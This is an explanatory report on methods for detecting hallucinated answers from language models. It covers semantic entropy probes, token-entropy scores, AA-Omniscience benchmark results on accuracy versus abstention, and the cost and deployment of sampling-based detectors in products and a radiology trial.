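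To train a probe, the researchers had the model answer a question once and saved a hidden state. They then drew ten samples, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. After repeating this for many questions, they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The trained probe only has to do this calculation, so it adds almost no computation to producing an answer.

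Training requires sampling, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. At the prices in the first table, labelling 10,000 short questions would cost at most about $435, which the developer would pay once per model version.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse when they used the hidden state from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore decline a question or start a search without the compute or delay of generating an answer.

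Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracked the model's uncertainty or something incidental. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. On a set of biomedical questions, however, some of the probe's success probably came from recognizing the many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings in the answers.

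The researchers also tested how well the probes detect wrong answers, compared with similar classifiers trained directly on whether answers were right. The two did about equally well on familiar kinds of questions. On datasets neither had seen in training, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. They still did not match sampling ten answers. Like semantic entropy itself, a probe trained to predict disagreement will also tend to miss errors the model repeats in every sample.

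These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but more recent work also finds useful signals before the model writes its first word. A classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built in 2026 measures whether the model is inclined to answer or abstain at that point, and its benefits carried over to new datasets and to models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. However, it learned to distinguish answerable questions from ones that no model could answer, rather than to detect facts that a particular model has failed to learn.

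Token probabilities offer another way to judge a single answer. The entropy of the next-token probabilities measures the model's uncertainty at each step. Perplexity, the usual summary, averages over the whole answer, so many predictable words can hide one very uncertain date. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), Villani, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorganChase combined the average entropy with the highest entropy of any token.

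Their calibrated entropy score ranks an answer's average and highest token entropy against token entropies from earlier answers, preferably correct ones. If the average is higher than 70 percent of these reference values and the highest is higher than 99 percent, the score is the square root of 0.70 × 0.99, or 0.83. If the highest exceeded only 75 percent, the score would be 0.72.

Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight sets of questions. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models, averaged over the eight sets. These results are for the version of the score that uses all earlier answers, right or wrong, as its reference. Kernel language entropy is a sampling-based detector that measures how similar the sampled answers are instead of sorting them into groups.

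| Signal | Answers used | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated entropy score | One | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Several | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Across all the models, the new score was statistically tied with the best sampling-based detectors. But all of these detectors did poorly here, and semantic entropy scored far below its 2024 average of 0.79, so this was not a high standard. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, graded the answers, and its mistakes may have lowered every score. The researchers also used the same answers as both reference and test. Perplexity did almost as well as the new score on these two models, so most of the saving was available before 2026.

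The score works less well on answers of fewer than ten tokens, because a short answer provides few entropies. Names and dates are often that short, and they are the easiest answers to compare across repeated samples. The score also cannot detect an error that the model makes with complete confidence.

The cheapest methods need the most access to the model:

| Method | Extra answers per question | What the method reads |
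|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | Text |
| Bayesian estimation | About 5 | Text and token probabilities |
| Two-answer consistency check | 1 | Text |
| Calibrated entropy score | 0 | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | Hidden states |

A company has full access to its own models, and so does anyone who runs an openly available one. Outside users of a closed model usually cannot see hidden states, and some companies also withhold token probabilities. These users can still generate a second answer and compare it with the first, but they have to pay for the extra answer.

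### Whether cost explains limited use

Ciosek and colleagues call ten samples per question prohibitively expensive in many practical cases, and Kossen and colleagues suggest that the cost may limit semantic entropy to the most critical uses. Both teams were introducing cheaper methods, so they had a reason to emphasize the cost, and neither studied how companies decide what to deploy.

The prices that customers already pay weaken the argument that repeated sampling is too expensive. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of an answer, so it costs as much as two Fable 5.2 answers at normal speed. Anthropic also advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a larger task. This differs from answering one question many times, but it shows that some customers will pay for far more computing than a ten-sample check needs.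 However, these customers are paying for speed or a better result, while a detector adds delay and often has no visible effect except a warning or a refusal.

The best argument that cost matters is that an operator pays for the check on every question and benefits only when the check catches an error. If the check costs *c* per question, a share *e* of the answers is wrong and the check catches a share *d* of those, each error caught costs

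*c* / (*e* × *d*)

In the *Nature* experiment, 44 percent of the OpenAI model's answers were wrong, and the check removed about 68 percent of those. At 1.6 cents per question, each error caught cost about 5 cents. But SimpleQA is unusually hard. If only 4 percent of answers were wrong and the check caught the same share, each error caught would cost 59 cents. At that lower error rate, using ten reasoning samples for a total of $4 per question would raise the cost to about $147 per error caught.

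Better models therefore make each caught error more expensive, unless the price of sampling falls as fast as the error rate. Prices are falling more slowly than that. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1.

Whether 59 cents is too much depends on how much harm an error does and who pays. A law firm would pay it to avoid citing a nonexistent case. A company that offers a free chatbot, or charges a flat monthly fee, would have to cover the cost itself, mostly for checking answers that were already correct.

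An operator can reduce the waste by choosing which answers to check. If the operator uses a single-answer score to pick only the most doubtful tenth of questions for a ten-sample check, the average question needs one extra answer, the same as in the two-answer check. However, a wrong answer with a low doubt score never gets the ten-sample check.

Cost is thus a good explanation for why a mass-market chatbot would not generate ten reasoning answers to every question. But a company that can read its own model's hidden states has been able to estimate semantic entropy at almost no cost since 2024. If such a company shows users no warning based on that estimate, cost is unlikely to be the main reason.

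## What released models do when they do not know

Outsiders usually can't see what a company runs between a model and its users, but they can ask a released model thousands of hard closed-book questions and count how often it answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has done this since November 2025 with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience.

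### How AA-Omniscience works

The original *AA-Omniscience* set (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

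The models have no search or other tools. The prompt tells them to give only the answer and to admit when they don't know it, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty. Another model sorts the replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the heat content of a ton of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, that counts as an abstention.

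If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the shares of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = *c*
- index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*) = *i*/(1 − *c*)

The index is a net score, so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. It runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 percent and an index of 20. The index is accuracy minus the share of questions answered wrongly, so GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 37 percent of the questions, which were very hard. It abstained or was partly correct on another 6 percent. Its hallucination rate was therefore 37/43, or 86 percent.

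### Why the hallucination rate misleads on its own

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions, even if it can answer few of them correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in the September 2026 standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Other models of that size answer very few of the questions correctly. In March 2026, *AA-Omniscience* listed an accuracy of 7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. If MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy is similar, it declines more than nine questions in ten.

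The rate can also rise while a model makes fewer errors. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of the questions wrong. One gets 40 percent right and abstains on the other 40 percent, so its rate is 20/60, or 33 percent. The other gets 75 percent right and abstains on 5 percent, so its rate is 20/25, or 80 percent. The second model has a higher rate even though it is more useful and makes no more errors.

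The index avoids both problems, but a program that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point per error. They add that even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions. The weakness also matters less now that the best models score far above 0.

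### More knowledge or more abstention

When the benchmark launched, only three models scored above 0: Claude 4.1 Opus, which led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) pointed out that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

The table shows several models from this period. All figures except the index are percentages, and some are calculated from the published measures. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

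| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 | 43 |

A higher index can come from a higher accuracy or from a lower hallucination rate. If *A* is the accuracy and *H* the hallucination rate, both written as shares, the index divided by 100 is *A* − *H*(1 − *A*). The change between two models then splits exactly into two parts:

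(1 + average *H*) × change in *A* − (1 − average *A*) × change in *H*

Each average is over the two models. The first part is larger than the change in accuracy because some of the new right answers replace wrong ones. The next table applies the formula to three pairs of models, in index points. The small mismatch in the last row is due to rounding.

| Change | From accuracy | From hallucination rate | Total |
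|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | +30 | −2 | +28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1 | +18 | +17 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 | +50 | −12 | +39 |

OpenAI and Anthropic made these gains entirely by getting more questions right. Fable 5.1 fails to answer correctly much less often than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it fails, it is more likely than Opus to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Google made its gain by reducing wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro, but it answered 22 percent of all questions wrong, down from 40 percent.

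OpenAI's next large gain was more like Google's. At maximum reasoning effort, the hallucination rate was 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this improvement did not reduce accuracy. If both models got about 60 percent of the questions right, the lower hallucination rate alone would add about 16 points to the index.

An earlier pair of OpenAI models shows the same thing more clearly. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had nearly the same accuracy as o4-mini and far fewer errors, but OpenAI published that comparison itself. AA-Omniscience provides an outside check with different questions. In Artificial Analysis' March figures, o4-mini got 25 percent right and 60 percent wrong, while GPT-5 mini (OpenAI's name for the newer model for developers) got 24 percent right and 41 percent wrong. With less reasoning, GPT-5 mini got 22 percent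 right and 33 percent wrong. The newer model abstained more but did not answer more questions correctly, though the difference was smaller than on SimpleQA.

### Results that run against steady progress

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model that guesses more also gets more questions right. Fable 5.1 may be an example. Its accuracy was 67.2 percent, up from 65.4 percent for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the two changes cancelled out, leaving the index unchanged.

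The shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly each rose by about 1.8 percentage points. The result would be the same if Fable 5.1 had learned nothing new but had answered another 3.6 percent of the questions and got half of them right. It may instead have learned some new facts and become more willing to guess on other questions. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the two models' replies to each question, which is not possible from the published totals.

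OpenAI's models also got worse on the index for a time. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 got 38 percent right and 32 percent wrong, for an index of about 6. Its successor GPT-5.2, with an even higher setting, got 44 percent right and 45 percent wrong, for an index of about −1. A test that counts only right answers would have scored GPT-5.2 higher.

How long a model reasons also affects whether it abstains, but not always in the same direction:

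| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 44% | 45% | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 41% | 45% | −4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 46% | 32% | 13 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered more questions, but fewer than half of the extra answers were right. Claude Opus 4.5, also given more reasoning, became both more accurate and more cautious. Any report of how often a released model hallucinates therefore needs to include its reasoning setting, which many chatbot users never see or choose.

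Small differences between months also mean little, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a different grading model for this benchmark in August 2026. Fable 5 scored 40 when first tested in June and 43 in later standings. Some of its answers came from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software can send that model requests flagged by its safety filter. This happened in about 8 percent of the tasks across all of Artificial Analysis' main tests, mostly on scientific questions. The score therefore reflects the service that Anthropic sells rather than Fable 5 alone.

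### The standings on a harder set of questions

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new set, so their scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones.

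At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. The lowest hallucination rates were 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+.

These figures are enough to work out how the first and third models differ:

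| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 scores 9 points higher. Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds about half a point per error. A penalty of 3 points suits a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be right, and at that penalty Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

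Gemini 4 Argon is another example of why the hallucination rate should be reported with accuracy. Its rate of 4 percent is the lowest of all, but its index was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. Together, these figures mean that it got at most about 48 percent of the questions right. It probably declines many questions that Carbon answers correctly.

Google's models have changed the most. The hallucination rate was 91 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and is 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, though their accuracies are similar (56 and 59 percent). The new questions explain some of the difference, but they can hardly explain all of it.

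Fable 5.1 was tested on both the old and the new questions, which makes Anthropic's progress easier to judge. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 an index of 37, 6 points below Fable 5.1. On the new ones, Opus 5.5 scored 2 points above Fable 5.1 because it made fewer errors. Its accuracy was no higher than 66 percent, so at most about 18 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 22 percent for Fable 5.1.

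### Abstention in a widely used ranking

Kalai and colleagues complained in 2025 that the tests on prominent leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining. That is no longer true of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one ranking of models. By March 2026, the index included the AA-Omniscience benchmark. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 8 percent of the index's total weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 4 percent to avoiding hallucinations, measured as 1 minus the hallucination rate. The current version raises these weights to 10 and 5 percent.

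The change is large enough to reorder closely ranked models. On these two components, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. If all 15 points were for accuracy, Fable 5.1 would lead 10.2 to 8.8.

However, under this formula, a program that refused every question would earn 5 of the 15 points, because its hallucination rate would be 0. If Fable 5.1 abstained on one in a hundred questions that it now gets right, its total would hardly change. It would lose 0.1 points for accuracy and gain about as much from a lower hallucination rate, because the extra abstentions would increase the rate's denominator. Using the index itself as the component would avoid this, because each right answer replaced by an abstention would then lower the score.

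Most of the ranking still doesn't reward abstaining. Another 10 percent comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Models are asked to state their confidence, but only right answers count towards the score. A wrong answer therefore scores the same at 10 percent confidence as at 99 percent, and an abstention scores no better.

It is unclear whether the new weights have changed how companies train their models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop in wrong answers came early in 2026, when developers already had a reason to care about this score. But in September, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate rose along with its accuracy. Under the June weights, the two changes together lowered its total by about 0.2 points. Its total still rose by 4 points because it did better on other tests, so a developer could easily overlook or accept such a loss.

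### How companies report their own results

A company's system card for a model can include tests that outsiders cannot run, but it is useful only if readers can tell what the company measured. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a hallucination rate from an internal test on the day it announced the model. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card gives almost no details of this test, not even the number of questions.

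OpenAI briefly lowered its published rates, but by the next evening it had restored the original 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AA-Omniscience, the same models had hallucination rates of 51 and 92 percent. These figures need not conflict with OpenAI's, because Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the replies that were not correct, and AA-Omniscience selects questions that leading models find hard. If Astra got about 62 percent of the questions right, it gave wrong answers to about 19 percent of all of them. Both tests show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, which is stronger evidence than either alone, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show how often Astra abstained.

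According to Fortune, the announcement also included a note that scores were the maximum at any effort setting. This rule is a particular problem for reporting hallucinations because GPT-5.2 had its highest accuracy and its lowest hallucination rate at different settings. A company that reported the best value for each would describe a combination that no single setting offers. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, wants companies that revise a score to explain what they changed about the test. For hallucinations, publishing the shares of right, wrong and abstaining replies at each setting would help as much.

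### Whether the scores reveal the method

These measurements reflect the combined effects of pretraining, later training, instructions and any software around the model. Artificial Analysis could not tell from them whether a rise in abstentions came from training that rewarded "I don't know", a new instruction, or a hidden detector that replaces doubtful answers.

On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of wrong answers was 18 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and its rate of right answers was less than 1 point lower. Adding a two-answer check to an otherwise unchanged Gemini 3 Pro would probably have lowered the rate of right answers more. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, comparing two answers from Gemini 3 Pro lowered its rate of wrong answers by 19 points and its rate of right answers by 10, although that experiment used different questions. Google may have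 trained Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose better when to abstain, or the model may have learned enough new facts to offset the right answers it withheld.

The scores also don't show which model is best at recognizing its own errors. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 63 percent of the questions in version 1.1 and gets about 7 percent of those wrong. Fable 5.1 answers about 90 percent and gets about 24 percent of those wrong. Carbon may be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may only apply a stricter cut-off for answering. To find out, a tester would have to rank Fable 5.1's answers by some measure of confidence, keep the highest-ranked answers until they covered 63 percent of all the questions, and count the errors among them. Fable 5.1 gets 68 percent of the questions right, so a perfect ranking would leave no errors.

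A sampling-based detector could supply that ranking. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the version 1.1 questions, and across 86 models, scores on these closely matched scores on the private ones. To measure how much a detector would add to a released model that already abstains, an outside researcher could ask the model each public question ten times and count how many of its wrong answers vary between samples.

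The results also depend on the prompt, which tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, something few people tell a chatbot. When Kim and colleagues added permission to say "I don't know", two small models expressed doubt about far more of the questions they had got wrong. If current models respond similarly, they guess more often in ordinary use than AA-Omniscience suggests, although ordinary questions are also much easier.

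## Where sampling detectors are used, and why not more widely

A programmer can now add a sampling-based detector to a chatbot with a few lines of code. Several organizations publish tools for this, mostly for people who build products on other companies' models. The documentation describes the available tools and how they work, but contains little information about how many products use them.

### Libraries and services

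UQLM is a free software library from CVS Health. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways the library scores an answer: comparing it with other samples, reading its token probabilities, asking a model to judge it, and averaging several of these scores. To compare samples, the library draws five extra answers by default, and it can replace the original answer with one that has the most common meaning. In the library's documentation, Bouchard and Chauhan rate the added cost of comparing samples as high and the added delay as medium to high.

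CVS Health's work on the library doesn't show that the company checks answers given to its own customers this way. Bouchard and Chauhan state that the examples in their paper are hypothetical and don't reflect the company's practices. About 1,000 people had bookmarked the library on the code-sharing site GitHub when Ecosyste.ms' *uqlm* recorded its statistics, which indicates that programmers are interested in it but not that products use it.

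NeMo Guardrails, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a toolkit that sits between a model and its users. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the toolkit's hallucination check as a variation on SelfCheckGPT for answers that have no supporting documents. The check draws two extra answers by default and asks the model whether the original agrees with them. The operator has to switch it on for chosen kinds of question, such as those about people, and decide whether a failed check blocks the answer or adds a warning.

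Red Hat includes the toolkit in its OpenShift AI platform (*Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*), so many companies could use the check without buying anything new. But NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* warns that the example prompts for such self-checks are only a starting point and that a real product needs further testing and adjustment.

Cleanlab, a San Francisco company, went further and sold a hosted service, the Trustworthy Language Model, that scores any model's answers from 0 to 1. By default, it draws eight samples to measure consistency and also has the model reflect on the answer. Cheaper settings use four samples or none. Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* claims that the service cuts wrong responses by 27 percent for GPT-4o and by 20 percent for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are Cleanlab's own figures, and developers have long since replaced all three models.

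Customers can also use the score after users have seen the answers. Langfuse's *Automated Evaluations with Cleanlab* describes how to find bad answers in a product's logs, which helps developers improve the product but comes too late to help those users. Arize AI, which sells monitoring software, describes a similar use of UQLM in *UQLM Confidence & Hallucination Risk*.

Cleanlab's future as a detector business is uncertain. Handshake, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, bought it in January 2026. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, promised to keep Cleanlab's data-cleaning package open source but did not say what would happen to the hosted score. The letter's figures on downloads and corporate users are for the data-cleaning package, so they are not evidence that large companies adopted repeated sampling.

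### A trial on medical images

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), radiologists at the university hospital in Aachen tested a detector on past cases. They put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each, and rejected questions whose answers varied too much in meaning. They used entropy cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3. Because they calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, 0.3 corresponds to about 0.69 nats, the entropy of answers split almost evenly between two meanings.

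With the stricter cut-off, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7 to 76.3 percent, but it answered only 334 of the questions. The detector removed about 77 percent of the wrong answers and 30 percent of the right ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 54.8 percent before filtering, and it answered 499 questions after filtering. The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.1's filtered accuracy as 63.8 percent, but combining the separate results for the two sets of images gives 68.3 percent.

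Much of the improvement came from rejecting one type of question. In the larger set, which had 500 teaching images, a quarter of the questions asked what was abnormal, and both models got fewer than 14 percent of these right. The table compares the detector with a rule that refuses all these questions and draws no extra samples. The last row of the table is calculated from the published results.

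| Rule | GPT-4o: answered | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4.1: answered | GPT-4.1: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 500 | 59.0% | 500 | 63.2% |
| Entropy cut-off of 0.6 | 392 | 72.2% | 447 | 69.4% |
| Entropy cut-off of 0.3 | 305 | 79.0% | 373 | 76.1% |
| Refuse questions about abnormalities | 375 | 74.1% | 375 | 80.0% |

With GPT-4.1, the simple rule beat the stricter cut-off while answering about as many questions. The detector's advantage is that it doesn't need graded answers to show which questions are hard. But on questions about abnormalities, which matter most to a doctor, GPT-4.1 was often consistent and wrong. The detector let through 31 of its answers to these questions, and only three were right.

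The check took about six seconds and cost 72 cents per question, including 61 cents for comparing the answers. Wienholt and colleagues consider this affordable for daily clinical work. They call the study a proof of concept, however, and say that general-purpose models are not yet suitable for diagnosing patients on their own. They ask for trials that follow the effect on radiologists and patients. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do much better on the images.

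Other medical work has also not reached routine use. Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested semantic entropy on exam questions in women's health. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it as a safety gate but reports no hospital that has installed one. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of which were empirical studies or tests of models.

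### What is known about the large chatbots

None of these tools or trials shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI compares samples before showing ordinary chatbot answers. OpenAI's system cards and Meta's Llama 3 report describe how the companies train and test their models, but companies do not have to list every program used with a model in such documents, so a detector could exist even if they do not mention one.

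The way a chatbot displays text is weak evidence of whether the company uses a sampling detector. If the chatbot shows each word as the model generates it, the company cannot have compared the finished reply with other samples before displaying it. The company could still sample short draft answers beforehand, read the model's hidden states, or check some replies later to guide training.

"Limited use" fairly describes what is visible: libraries, a check that operators must switch on, a hosted score and tests on past cases. Companies may use sampling detectors more widely in private, and a public count of products with such a detector would not settle whether they do. The explanations below address why users see so little of this method.

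### Deciding what to do with a score

A detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how the product responds to it. Cleanlab's *Quickstart* lists several responses to a low score: adding a warning, opening with "I'm not sure", showing search results instead, generating a new answer, or passing the question to a person or a more expensive AI system. These responses differ greatly in cost and in how they affect the user.

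Warnings lose their value if too many are false alarms. Suppose 4 of 100 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 3 of them but also 5 of the 96 right ones. Five of the eight warnings would be false, and users could reasonably learn to ignore them. The detector is quite good, but right answers so outnumber wrong ones that most warnings are false even though it rarely flags a right answer.

An operator who switches models also has to choose the cut-off again. In the Aachen trial, the same cut-off let GPT-4o answer 47 percent of the questions and GPT-4.1 answer 71 percent. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that models' answers varied less on real cases of rare disease than on medical exam questions, so a hospital that set its cut-off on exam questions might reject too few answers about real patients.

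Showing users an explanation for a low score can add a false statement to a doubtful answer. In the tutorial *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, Cleanlab asks for the ISBN of R. F. Kuang's novel *Katabasis*. The service gives the model's answer a score of 0.41, low enough to justify a warning. But the explanation it generates also casts doubt on the book's existence, although Kuang published the novel in 2025.

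Despite these difficulties, a product can use a score without showing it to anyone. A low score could trigger a web search, as uncertainty expressed by a trained model might, or send the answer to a reviewer. Bouchard and Chauhan suggest such targeted review for systems that produce too many answers for people to check them all. Deciding how to act on a low score is therefore hardest for a general chatbot that has no reviewers and whose developer doesn't know how much an error would harm the user. A hospital or law firm usually knows who can check an answer and how much harm a mistake could do.

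Even with reviewers, a detector's effect on people is hard to predict. Wienholt and colleagues leave open whether frequent rejections would make radiologists trust the system or stop using it. They also say radiologists might rely too much on the answers that pass.

### Long answers and agents' actions

Long answers are harder to compare than short ones, because two good reports on the same subject can contain different facts. The UQLM library handles long text by splitting the original reply into claims and comparing each claim with each extra sample. With 20 claims and five extra samples, this takes 100 comparisons. The library can then delete the doubtful claims and rebuild the text from the rest. Bouchard and Chauhan rate the latency of this method as high to very high.

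Sampling detectors are also hard to use on agents, which carry out tasks by using software, because an agent's samples can differ without any being wrong. Ten samples of its next step might propose four different flights, all acceptable. Each step depends on the result of the last, so a full check would have to draw new samples at every step. At ten samples per step, a 50-step task would need 500 extra model calls. The system would also have to compare the proposals before acting on any of them, since it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

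However, many actions contain something definite to compare. If an agent is about to refund a customer, ten samples should agree on the amount. For code, UQLM checks whether programs do the same thing rather than whether their text matches. Cleanlab advertises its score for agents and tool use, though this is the company's own claim. OpenHalDet's tests on software tools suggest that the signal can remain useful outside ordinary questions.

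This explanation fits research assistants that write long reports and agents with many acceptable choices. It does not explain why chatbots show no visible warnings when people ask short factual questions. A company could use a small classifier to identify these questions, as HaluGate already does.

### Changing the model or adding software around it

A company that develops a model can use repeated sampling during training to teach the model to recognize what it doesn't know. This benefits every user, and the company stops paying for the samples when training ends. A customer who rents access to a closed model can only add software before and after it, so using repeated sampling as a check means continuing to pay for extra samples. However, the customer can add the check immediately and keep it when switching to another company's model.

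The origin of the public tools supports this explanation. CVS Health and Cleanlab built theirs to work with other companies' models, and NVIDIA designed its toolkit for application developers. Meta, which could change Llama 3, used repeated sampling to decide which questions the model should learn to refuse. Cleanlab's sale also fits this explanation. Northcutt told customers that unreliable answers remained their biggest problem with AI and that the company would now tackle it "upstream", by improving the data used to train leading models.

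But a single sale is weak evidence about the industry. Handshake sells training data, so it had a commercial reason to move Cleanlab's work toward training data whether or not the trust score succeeded. Developers also don't rely only on training. Anthropic, for example, already runs a safety filter around Claude Fable 5 and could put a factual check in the same place.

Developers control the model, which explains why they would try training first. It does not explain why they would stop there, since a second check could catch some of the errors that remain after training. The explanation is strongest for outside customers, who often cannot see token probabilities or hidden states and so have more use for repeated sampling than the developer does.

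### When an insurer should pay for ten samples

A home insurer's chatbot might answer 10,000 questions a month about what a policy covers. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices used earlier, checking each answer by drawing and comparing ten more about a long, stored policy document costs about 15 cents per question. The other figures here are assumptions. The chatbot is wrong 3 percent of the time, and the check catches 60 percent of those errors but also flags 5 percent of the right answers. An employee reviews each flagged answer, at a cost of $4, and corrects it if necessary.

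In a month, the samples cost $1,500. The check catches 180 of the 300 errors and flags 485 right answers, so staff review 665 answers for $2,660. The total is $4,160, or about $23 for each error caught. If a wrong answer costs the insurer $100 on average in complaints and compensation, the check prevents $18,000 of losses and is clearly worth buying. If most errors only lead to another phone call that costs $10, the check prevents $1,800 of losses, which is less than it costs.

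In general, let *c* be the cost of checking a question, *r* the cost of a review, *e* the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of right answers flagged. The check pays for itself if an average error costs more than

[*c* + *r*(*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*)] / (*ed*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|
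| As above | $23 |
| The check itself is free | $15 |
| The check costs 72 cents, as in the Aachen trial | $55 |
| It flags 20 percent of right answers | $55 |
| It catches only 20 percent of errors | $61 |
| Only 0.3 percent of answers are wrong | $198 |

In the first case, reviewing flagged answers costs more than drawing the samples, so checking for very minor errors would not be worthwhile even if the detector were free. The insurer would also need to measure how many errors the check catches, since it will miss any misreading of the policy that the model repeats in every sample.

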